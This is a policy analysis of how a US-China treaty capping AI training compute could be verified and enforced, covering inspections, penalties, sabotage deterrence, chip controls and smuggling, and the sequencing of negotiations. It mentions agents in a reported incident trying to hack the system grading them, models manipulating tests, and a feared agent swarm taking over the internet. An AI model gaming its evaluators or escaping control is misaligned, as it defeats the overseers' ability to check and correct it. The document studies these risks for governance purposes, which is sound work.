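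*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) considers a verification system that governments could quickly add to existing data centres. The system could in principle use off-the-shelf parts, and confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Inspectors would check the wiring, seals and access controls without having to examine the inside of each chip. This approach seems better suited to a first agreement than one that depends on a new generation of chips, although the equipment would still have to withstand attempts to deceive it.

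The choice of inspectors also matters. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's factories. An international agency handles inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. The Alva Myrdal Centre expects an AI treaty to need a mixture of existing arrangements. Baker and colleagues think countries may trust a neutral body more with their secrets, but such a body would take longer to set up and lack the intelligence resources of a great power. The United States and China would probably keep gathering intelligence on each other whatever body they created.

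Inspectors could begin with methods that reveal little and ask for more only if something looked wrong. A power meter outside a military data centre reveals much less than a review of its code. If the readings didn't match the country's declaration, inspectors could ask for an explanation and then for limited access. The chemical weapons treaty gives members the right to request inspections anywhere at short notice, and the inspected country can't refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. An AI treaty might make such inspections routine by selecting some sites at random, so that a request wouldn't amount to an accusation.

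If the two governments couldn't agree on access, they could follow the example of the 1963 test ban treaty and restrict only what they can check from outside. The cap would then have to be high, covering only runs that need tens of thousands of chips in one place for months. It would still allow many of the smaller runs that the MIRI draft would ban.

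## Responding to violations and to countries that stay out

If a party secretly exceeds a compute cap, the other parties can withdraw the benefits it received for joining. Under international law, a treaty can't bind a country that never signed it unless that country consents. The parties can give such a country reasons to join, refuse to supply it or, at the extreme, attack it.

### Penalties for a party that cheats

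The MIRI draft provides for consultation, sanctions and force. Other treaties and proposals suggest intermediate responses. The table's entries on who decides follow the draft for its three responses and are suggestions for the rest.

| Response | Suitable occasion | Who decides | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Chips missing from a register | Any party | The accused uses the time to hide evidence |
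| Published findings | A discrepancy that the accused can't explain | The technical body | Secrets leak |
| Loss of benefits | Refusal to admit inspectors | A joint body, without the accused's vote | Hospitals and schools lose access too |
| Sanctions | A confirmed breach | The council calls for them, and each government imposes its own | Governments with trade at stake hold back |
| Cut-off of chips | A confirmed breach that continues | Supplier countries | The accused builds its own chip industry faster |
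| Release of others from their limits | A breach that gives the accused a lead | Each party, to a matching extent | The race resumes |
| Force | Imminent development of superintelligence | Any party alone, with a review afterwards | War |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them can suspend its own obligations. An AI treaty could allow only a partial suspension. If China trained a model with twice the permitted compute, for example, the United States might train one of the same size and then return to the cap. China would lose its advantage and the treaty would survive, but there would be two dangerous models instead of one.

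Early responses have to be mild because many accusations will be wrong. Suppose inspectors monitor 500 sites, two of which are cheating. Each year their instruments raise an alarm at 90 per cent of the cheating sites and 1 per cent of the honest ones. The inspectors should expect about five false alarms and 1.8 true ones a year, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would come from honest sites.

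Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused country would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The accuser could then request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party could search vehicles leaving the site. To limit harassment, both countries would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

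The dispute procedure sets no specific penalty for a false accusation. The chemical weapons treaty lets its council consider charging a country for some of the cost of an abusive inspection request. An AI treaty could do the same, as long as it didn't charge countries for honest mistakes.

### Accusations against the United States or China

The MIRI draft offers the fewest moderate responses in the most important dispute, one between the United States and China. A challenge inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose only initial members are those two countries, so China could veto a US request to inspect a Chinese site. It could also block a formal finding against itself. The United States would still have the technical body's evidence, which the body must share in full with both governments, but its remaining responses would be unilateral sanctions, withdrawal, sabotage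 or a military strike.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has similar penalties but a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the parties would elect the other ten. The council could order an inspection anywhere, including in the United States or China, with eight votes, and no member would have a veto. That would make the rules much easier to enforce against a great power, but it would also be harder to persuade one to sign.

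The chemical weapons treaty offers a compromise, in which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. In a council of two, either government could demand an inspection, and only both together could cancel it. Each would give up its veto over inspections of its own sites in return for the other doing the same.

### The use of force

Under the MIRI draft, a party could take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that anyone was developing superintelligence in breach of the limits, or was about to. It could take them against other parties, countries that have withdrawn and countries that never joined. They include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres. Except in an emergency, the party would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

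The attacker would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It couldn't use the attack to annex territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these requirements, and the council would review it afterwards. The United States or China could presumably block an adverse finding here too.

Scher and colleagues include the use of force in their treaty text, though many agreements leave it out. They think a clear threat deters better and that a written clause can also restrict how governments use force. They argue that a state which believed its survival was at risk would act whatever the treaty said. Their precedents include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

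Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which tested one in 2006, faced UN sanctions that failed to stop its programme. The precedents are therefore weak evidence that anyone would bomb a data centre in China or the United States. A weaker country could reasonably conclude that the clause was aimed at countries like itself.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model isn't one in any ordinary sense. The Charter also overrides other treaties, so the parties couldn't make it lawful to bomb a country that hasn't joined just by agreeing to it. The Security Council could authorise an attack, but any of its five permanent members could veto it.

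The conditions for using force also need narrowing. The annotated draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That could include a laboratory that trained a medical model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Force would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but each government would judge that for itself before attacking. Drafters could reserve force for much larger breaches.

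### Deterrence through sabotage

Some strategists expect governments to sabotage one another's AI projects whether or not a treaty allows it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now at Meta.

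One argument is that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it, so the state would try to disable the project before completion. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training so that the model turned out badly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually use missiles or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and the builders would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that expected this response might not start the project.

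*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making this standoff safer by having governments agree on what each step of escalation means, build large data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. The aim is to spare data centres that only serve customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a treaty could work without such threats, because each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

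But sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and that even Stuxnet probably hit only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Suppose a project costs 10 and success is worth 100, leaving aside the risk of catastrophe. If sabotage stopped the project 80 per cent of the time, the builder could still expect a net gain of 10. Sabotage would have to work more than 90 per cent of the time to deter the builder.

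Researchers at RAND add that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage would still push governments towards less risky methods and make them spend money on defence. This is plausible, but it would only slow the race.

Governments would also struggle to know when to act. Hendrycks suggests attacking when a rival hands AI research over entirely to AI systems. But automation increases gradually, and MIRI doubts that foreign spies could tell when a laboratory had reached that point. Inspections might help, but under MAIM a government gets inspections by threatening sabotage, and it needs good information to make that threat convincing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns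 that each side might attack early because it expected the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without their proposal. They also say most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. But if laboratories became very resistant to hacking, governments might be able to threaten them only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this situation dangerously unstable.

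MIRI would rather set the limit earlier, at the chips and data centres needed for frontier AI, through a cap on compute. Inspectors checking compliance with the cap would also supply much of the information that states would lack under MAIM. Sabotage therefore looks more useful as a last resort for enforcing a treaty than as a substitute for one.

### Denying chips to countries outside

Most countries that stayed out would depend on the treaty's members for chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would use this dependence. A new international agency would check whether each country regulated frontier AI properly. Countries that failed or refused the check couldn't import large quantities of the most advanced chips, but could become eligible later by changing their rules. Belfield models the agreement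 on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without international safeguards.

Belfield would start with a registry that records every advanced chip from factory to disposal. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, would be enough to begin. Random audits would come next, followed by security features in the chips themselves. Suppliers would refuse to sell to countries that hadn't qualified only after those steps. He expects the threat of refusal to last because chips go out of date quickly, so a country can't rely on a stockpile. Like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade in CFCs, the agreement would need only the main producers to take part.

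In 2024 Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. China's absence would matter more now that Huawei, its leading AI chip company, is looking for customers abroad. NDTV reported in September that Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. China could join the treaty and also refuse to supply outsiders, or stay out and sell them what the other producers withheld.

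### How chips and models get through

Belfield described smuggling as relatively small, citing most assessments at the time, but later figures are less reassuring. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reached China by the end of 2025, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). A single operator with 290,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 50 days. The chips are probably spread among many owners, but the wide range shows how little outsiders know about where they went.

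Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a Bangkok company that, officials say, lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run them. The servers went to China, and the smugglers allegedly used a hairdryer to move labels from real machines to dummies meant to fool inspectors. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that local salespeople, who have a reason to keep selling, often carry out the inspections. Independent inspectors could have each server run a calculation, which a dummy couldn't do.

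Renting chips used to be easier than smuggling them, because American controls covered where a chip went but not who used it. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said Moonshot AI had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Washington now restricts rentals and requires licences to ship advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains.

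Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States acted as intermediaries, leasing or selling chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A Secure Chips Agreement would therefore have to cover the owners and customers of chip buyers as well as the country of delivery.

China's own chips are a longer-term weakness in any threat to cut off chip sales. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the country's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 per cent from about 95 per cent in 2022. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Huawei still trails Nvidia, according to The Standard, but a country that couldn't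 buy from Nvidia might accept a slower chip.

A chip ban does even less to control open-weight models. An outsider with 1,000 smuggled H100s could download one and post-train it with 10²³ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about three days. The parties could stop their own developers from publishing the weights of more powerful models, so that the models available to outsiders gradually fell behind.

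### Does trade law allow the exclusion?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid most export bans and require members to treat one another equally. The rules allow exceptions for protecting human life and for essential security interests, and a similar security exception covers services such as rented computing. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine that panels can review whether a government has properly used the security exception. The United States maintains that each government decides this for itself.

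China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, but the complaint is unlikely to stop them. The WTO's appeals body lost the members it needed to hear cases in 2019, so a country that loses a panel ruling can appeal and leave the case unresolved. Trade law would therefore do little to stop the treaty's members from excluding outsiders, though ignoring it would make the treaty look less legitimate.

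The parties could instead ask the WTO for a waiver. In 2003 it granted one for the Kimberley Process, whose members refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside their certification scheme. If WTO members can't reach a consensus, three-quarters of them must support the waiver. A rule that let any country qualify by adopting certified regulation would be much easier to defend than a list of banned countries.

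### A data centre outside the treaty

Suppose the United States, China and the main chip suppliers have agreed to ban training runs above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Satellite images then show that a country outside the treaty has started building a 140-megawatt data centre, large enough for 100,000 chips. The site might be used to train a model above the limit or only to serve customers. If the builders match the fastest expansion of a frontier data centre so far, it will open in four months.

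| Time | United States | China | Chip suppliers and other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | Shares its images and asks the builder's government what the site is for | Asks the same question and checks whether Chinese companies are involved | Search their orders for chips and cooling equipment bound for the site |
| Weeks 3–6 | Offers chips and model access in return for inspections | Makes the offer jointly | Hold back deliveries until inspectors get in |
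| Weeks 7–12 | Closes rented computing accounts and threatens sanctions | Does the same, and stops Huawei's sales | Trace smuggled chips and prepare their own sanctions |
| Weeks 13–17 | Imposes sanctions and goes to the UN Security Council | Supports the resolution, or at least doesn't veto it | Join the sanctions and keep the offer open |

The parties would have more time than the table suggests. With all its chips, the site would need another 145 days to exceed the cap, so almost nine months would pass between the first images and a finished model. If the cut-off left it with only 10,000 smuggled chips, the run would take four years. But under MIRI's much lower cap, the full site could exceed the limit on its first day, so the parties would have to settle the matter before the site opened.

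Waiting too long could break the agreement even if the site turned out to be harmless. Under a four-month notice period, a party that wanted to be free of the treaty's limits by opening day would have to announce its withdrawal in the first week, when it knew almost nothing about the site. If Washington did so, Beijing would probably follow, and the treaty could collapse over a site still under construction. To reduce this risk, drafters could allow a conditional notice that lapses once inspectors confirm that the site is harmless. Delay would also make the parties more suspicious of each other. If Huawei chips turned up at the site, for example, Washington might suspect Beijing of using the country to get around the limits on China.

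An early attack could do just as much damage. A missile strike in the second month of construction would kill workers and might destroy a building meant for an ordinary cloud service. Other countries outside the treaty would have a reason to hide their data centres, and China might wonder whether the United States would treat a Chinese site the same way. Sanctions could also backfire if the country building the site could not end them by admitting inspectors.

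If the builder got its chips and still refused inspection, Washington and Beijing would have up to 145 days during training to agree on a harsher response. A cyberattack on the cooling system would risk fewer lives than missiles and might delay the training run long enough for more talks. The government that carried it out should tell the other first, because an unexplained attack on one data centre could make both governments fear for their own data centres.

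## Putting the steps in order

Governments can't use any of these responses until they have signed an agreement, and so far Washington and Beijing have little more than a dialogue and an incident channel. Proposals for moving from there to a binding limit differ on who should act first. Much of the disagreement is about how long the American lead will last and how soon AI will become dangerous.

### Amodei's three steps

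*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out a three-step plan. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make each model safe, and outsiders time to confirm that they have, without halting training. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The first step is for each frontier company to embed a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, with ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as the company's internal risk teams, according to The Indian Express. They would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and by November it had begun working with evaluators.

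Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that bank examiners work for the regulator, while an AI company would choose and hire its own evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact. A treaty would need evaluators the company couldn't dismiss. It would need more than that for Beijing because, as Wagman points out, evaluators solve the problem inside a laboratory but not between rivals.

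In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law would prevent such agreements. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei would start with a ban on AI help with biological weapons and required testing of powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow. He considers a full pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

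He models the speed limit on SALT, the US-Soviet arms talks that capped missile launchers. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside a data centre. The 60-to-90-day waiting period for new models that Amodei proposed in November is easier to check because it runs from a date, but someone would still have to be inside the company to check it.

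The United States would keep its lead throughout, using chip controls and protection against theft and distillation. Amodei argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. This fits badly with his warning in the same essay that a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. If that warning is right, the room to negotiate would come years too late. Amodei says the steps needn't come strictly in order, so Washington could open narrow talks at once, but it would then be asking Beijing to cooperate while tightening the controls Beijing most wants removed.

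### MIRI's stages

Scher and colleagues don't think a lead gives enough time to be worth protecting. They estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want the coalition led by the United States and China to eventually include almost everyone.

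The paper proposing the draft treaty presents the full ban as an end goal, to be reached in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The draft's requirements imply much of the order. A government can't limit training until it knows where the chips are, and it can't be sure of that until the other side admits inspectors. Under the draft, inspectors would begin with continuous physical access to the chips. As engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips, owners could use them for more purposes with fewer inspections.

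Early stages can be useful even if the later ones never happen, because two governments that have exchanged chip counts are less likely to overestimate each other. But they require each side to reveal secrets before anyone has accepted a limit. A country might hand over its register and then find that the other has lost interest in the next stage. Small, simultaneous disclosures would reduce that risk but take longer, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes verification harder as chips spread and AI speeds up its own development.

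### Pausing before negotiating

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests starting with American law and extending it abroad. It lists four options, the easiest of which is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. One of two longer-lasting rules would then replace the pause. One would require companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish. The other would allow them to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The fourth and hardest option is a limit on the risk each company creates, as estimated by independent assessors.

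Washington could tighten that ceiling if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. The two countries could begin to restrain each other this way without signing anything, provided each could see what the other was doing.

Lifland (2026), writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause American AI research as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show Beijing that Washington was serious. If negotiations still failed, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China. A pause is a more convincing signal than a speech because the US gives something up. But MIRI estimates that a pause leaves about six months to reach a deal, and a Chinese government that preferred catching up could stall.

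Milder measures would cause shorter delays. Lifland's group modelled a 60-to-90-day waiting period that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. In the median result, it delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if it stayed in force throughout. The company's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this. The forecasts are very uncertain, but none of these delays looks long enough to cover a slow negotiation.

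### Allies first or China first

The best argument for starting with allies is that they hold most of what a treaty would need. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* says democracies have a substantial lead in compute and calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Allies could test inspections on one another first, because a leak among them would do less harm, and then offer China a working system. The bank capital rules spread roughly this way.

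But China may want to join an AI club much less than foreign banks wanted access to New York and London, especially if the club's first joint act is to tighten chip controls. Beijing would then have good reason to see the safety rules as part of the same campaign and speed up its own chip industry, and the allies would have intensified the rivalry that the treaty was meant to contain.

A club of democracies would also miss many of the models that people use. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. In poorer countries, Chinese models handled about two-thirds of the text. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but users of Chinese models would be hard to reach with rules that China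 had no part in writing.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* instead proposes starting a UN General Assembly process on verification and giving the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. This would be fairer but probably slower, and the current US administration opposes new oversight bodies.

The argument for starting with China is that any limit would achieve little unless China joins. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the US and China could attract or pressure nearly all other countries. The talks could start small. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts in government agencies hold regular exchanges without bargaining, and that red lines wait until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

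A deal between the US and China can fail in Washington, Beijing or anywhere else. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talking to China but signing nothing, on the grounds that China might leave a treaty and build freely while others were still bound, or stay in and cheat. Both dangers are real and are reasons to have inspections and an exit plan before signing, but they don't show that a treaty with those protections would be worse than a race.

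Other governments could also reject the result. Countries that supply chips might refuse to carry out a treaty they hadn't seen before it was signed, and India might object as it did to the nuclear treaty. Most countries can join later without much harm, but the chip suppliers need to join at the start because a cap depends on their records and their willingness to stop deliveries.

It is therefore better to open narrow talks with China now, and to consult the suppliers and bring in other countries while the text can still change. Allies can agree on safety standards in the meantime. Those standards should be open to any country that meets them, including China, or the talks will suffer.

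### Limits that wait for a warning sign

Governments that disagree about the danger could sign a conditional agreement, in which limits start only when an agreed warning sign appears. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a similar arrangement for companies, called an if-then commitment. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to keep consumers from easily getting that help, delaying the model if necessary. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* applies the idea to a deal between Trump and Xi. A president who thinks AI is "almost completely good" might sign such a deal, because if he is right, its limits will never start.

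Wagman would have the two governments negotiate the conditions for slowing AI development rather than its overall speed. Her warning signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, cleverer attempts to manipulate tests, unusual jumps in compute, and practices that leave people less able to see what autonomous systems are doing. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards against it, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before that capability arrived.

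*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with two thresholds, one for training compute and one for risk. Above a set amount of compute, auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its management, so a developer could predict before training whether it would be audited. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if it judged from the audit that the risk was unacceptable. The compute thresholds in the proposals the paper reviews run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so countries that agreed to have a threshold could still disagree widely about where to set it. Neither the US nor China has an institute with the power to stop a company.

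A trigger has to be much more specific than a list of worries. Two governments can argue for months about whether a rise in compute is "unusual", which a fixed threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP for a declared run, would avoid. The treaty would have to name the test, the score that triggers action and the testers, and say whether companies must submit unreleased models. It would also have to specify which work stops, how quickly, and what would let it resume. Finally, it would need a rule for what happens if Washington says a Chinese model has crossed the threshold and Beijing denies it.

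The hardest term to agree on may be which countries have to stop development when a model crosses a capability threshold. American models will probably reach any threshold first. If only the country that crosses it has to stop, the treaty works like a unilateral American pause until China reaches the same point. If both countries have to stop at once, China has to accept staying in second place. Negotiators could compromise by letting Chinese developers continue under inspection up to the level that triggered the halt, but the United States would want something in return.

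The choice of test also matters. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may be able to answer questions about biology without being able to help someone make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would convince a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Such a trial would provide strong evidence, but it could take months.

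Delays in testing and enforcement can make a trigger come too late. Suppose the treaty bars models that can complete tasks that take a person 400 hours. Testers examine models every three months and need a month to report, and governments take two more months to confirm the result and stop the work. Development could continue for up to six months after a model crossed the trigger. If the task length models can handle doubles every four months, it would grow 2.8-fold in that time, so the trigger would have to be set at about 140 hours. If it doubles every three months, models could reach 560 hours under the same trigger.

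An early trigger would start limits almost at once, which won't win over people who signed because they expected none. Shortening the delay is better. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers coordinate a pause whenever a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. A treaty could likewise make the pause automatic and have governments review it afterwards, though this would cause some unnecessary pauses. The treaty should also keep a backstop based on compute. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the system that was grading them, and a trigger based on tests alone works only if models don't succeed at this.

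### Talks against the clock

American and Soviet negotiators opened the START talks in June 1982, and their presidents signed the treaty in July 1991, nine years that included a break of more than a year. AI negotiators will probably have much less time. According to Goldstein, Anthropic reported in June that the length of tasks its models can reliably complete alone has doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would increase 64-fold during two years of talks. If models could complete 16-hour tasks when the talks began, their successors could complete tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, when the talks ended.

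The rate is uncertain. Anthropic is describing its own industry, and METR's figures from January 2026 put the doubling time at about three months since 2024 but more than six months since 2019. Over two years, those rates give increases of nearly 300-fold and about 13-fold. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody has a reliable measure of the latest models. A model that can do tasks 64 times as long also isn't 64 times as dangerous. Extending the trend over START's nine years gives a factor of 134 million, which is a reason to distrust extrapolating that far. Even at the slowest of these rates, models would be very different after two years of talks.

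The nuclear test ban of 1963 followed nearly five years of intermittent negotiation, but the final round in Moscow lasted less than two weeks. By then the governments understood the technical problems and were willing to leave underground tests out of the ban. Most of the work on an AI treaty could also happen before the leaders are ready to sign.

It would also be safer for negotiators to settle the formula early and the numbers last, so that the numbers are not out of date by the signing. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a compute cap chosen at the start of two years of talks would permit nine times as much effective compute by the end. Once set, the numbers would need regular review. Some of the proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' survey include a yearly review and others a review every couple of months, and faster progress favours the shorter interval.

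### What can start before a deal

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed approach if nobody works out the mechanisms now. Several of those mechanisms don't need a treaty.

Mandatory incident reporting, which Triolo recommended for the incident channel, is one of them. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests a common definition of an incident that includes stolen model parameters, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards and significant loss of control, and a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. The deadline would presumably run from discovery, so regulators would also have to check that companies were looking for incidents.

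The channel also needs thresholds for when one government should notify the other. According to several accounts that Yang cites, in late September the channel amounted to an open line between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. Specialists could prepare the thresholds for the two officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes presenting, at forums in Shanghai and Beijing, a method borrowed from intelligence work for spotting early signs of lost control over AI. Both governments could also pay for trials of verification equipment and invite each other's experts to attack it, without committing to use it.

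### A checklist

Several of these steps can run at the same time. The third column shows which ones can't start without the others.

| Step | Who must act | What it needs first | Sign that it is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Require incident reports | Congress or US agencies, and Chinese regulators | A definition of a serious incident | Companies in both countries have filed reports under binding rules |
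| 2. Make the incident channel work | Technical staff in both governments | Step 1, a notification threshold and a deadline | Both sides answer a test alert in time |
| 3. Put independent evaluators inside laboratories | Both governments and their frontier companies | Legal access and protection from dismissal | Evaluators publish a finding that a company disputes, and keep their access |
| 4. Test verification equipment | Research agencies, chipmakers and volunteer data centres | Money, and sites without military secrets | Hostile experts from both countries fail to fool it |
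| 5. Consult chip suppliers | Washington and Beijing, with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | A draft text and an offer of votes or benefits | Suppliers publish matching export rules |
| 6. Pass laws that can stop a training run | Congress and the Chinese leadership | Evidence from step 3, and a named authority | Each authority halts a run in an exercise |
| 7. Register the chips | Both governments and the suppliers | Steps 4 and 5, and limits on how others use the data | Spot checks match declarations and delivery records |
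| 8. Sign the cap or trigger | The US president and Xi, then Congress | Steps 3 to 7, and agreed terms for exit and violations | The text gives a number, a tester and a deadline, and US law makes it binding |
| 9. Start inspections | The treaty body and both governments | Step 8, and inspectors whom both sides accept | Inspectors have visited declared sites in both countries and reported on them |
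| 10. Bring in other countries | The first parties | Step 9, and benefits that Washington can't cancel at will | New parties have voted, received benefits and opened their own sites |
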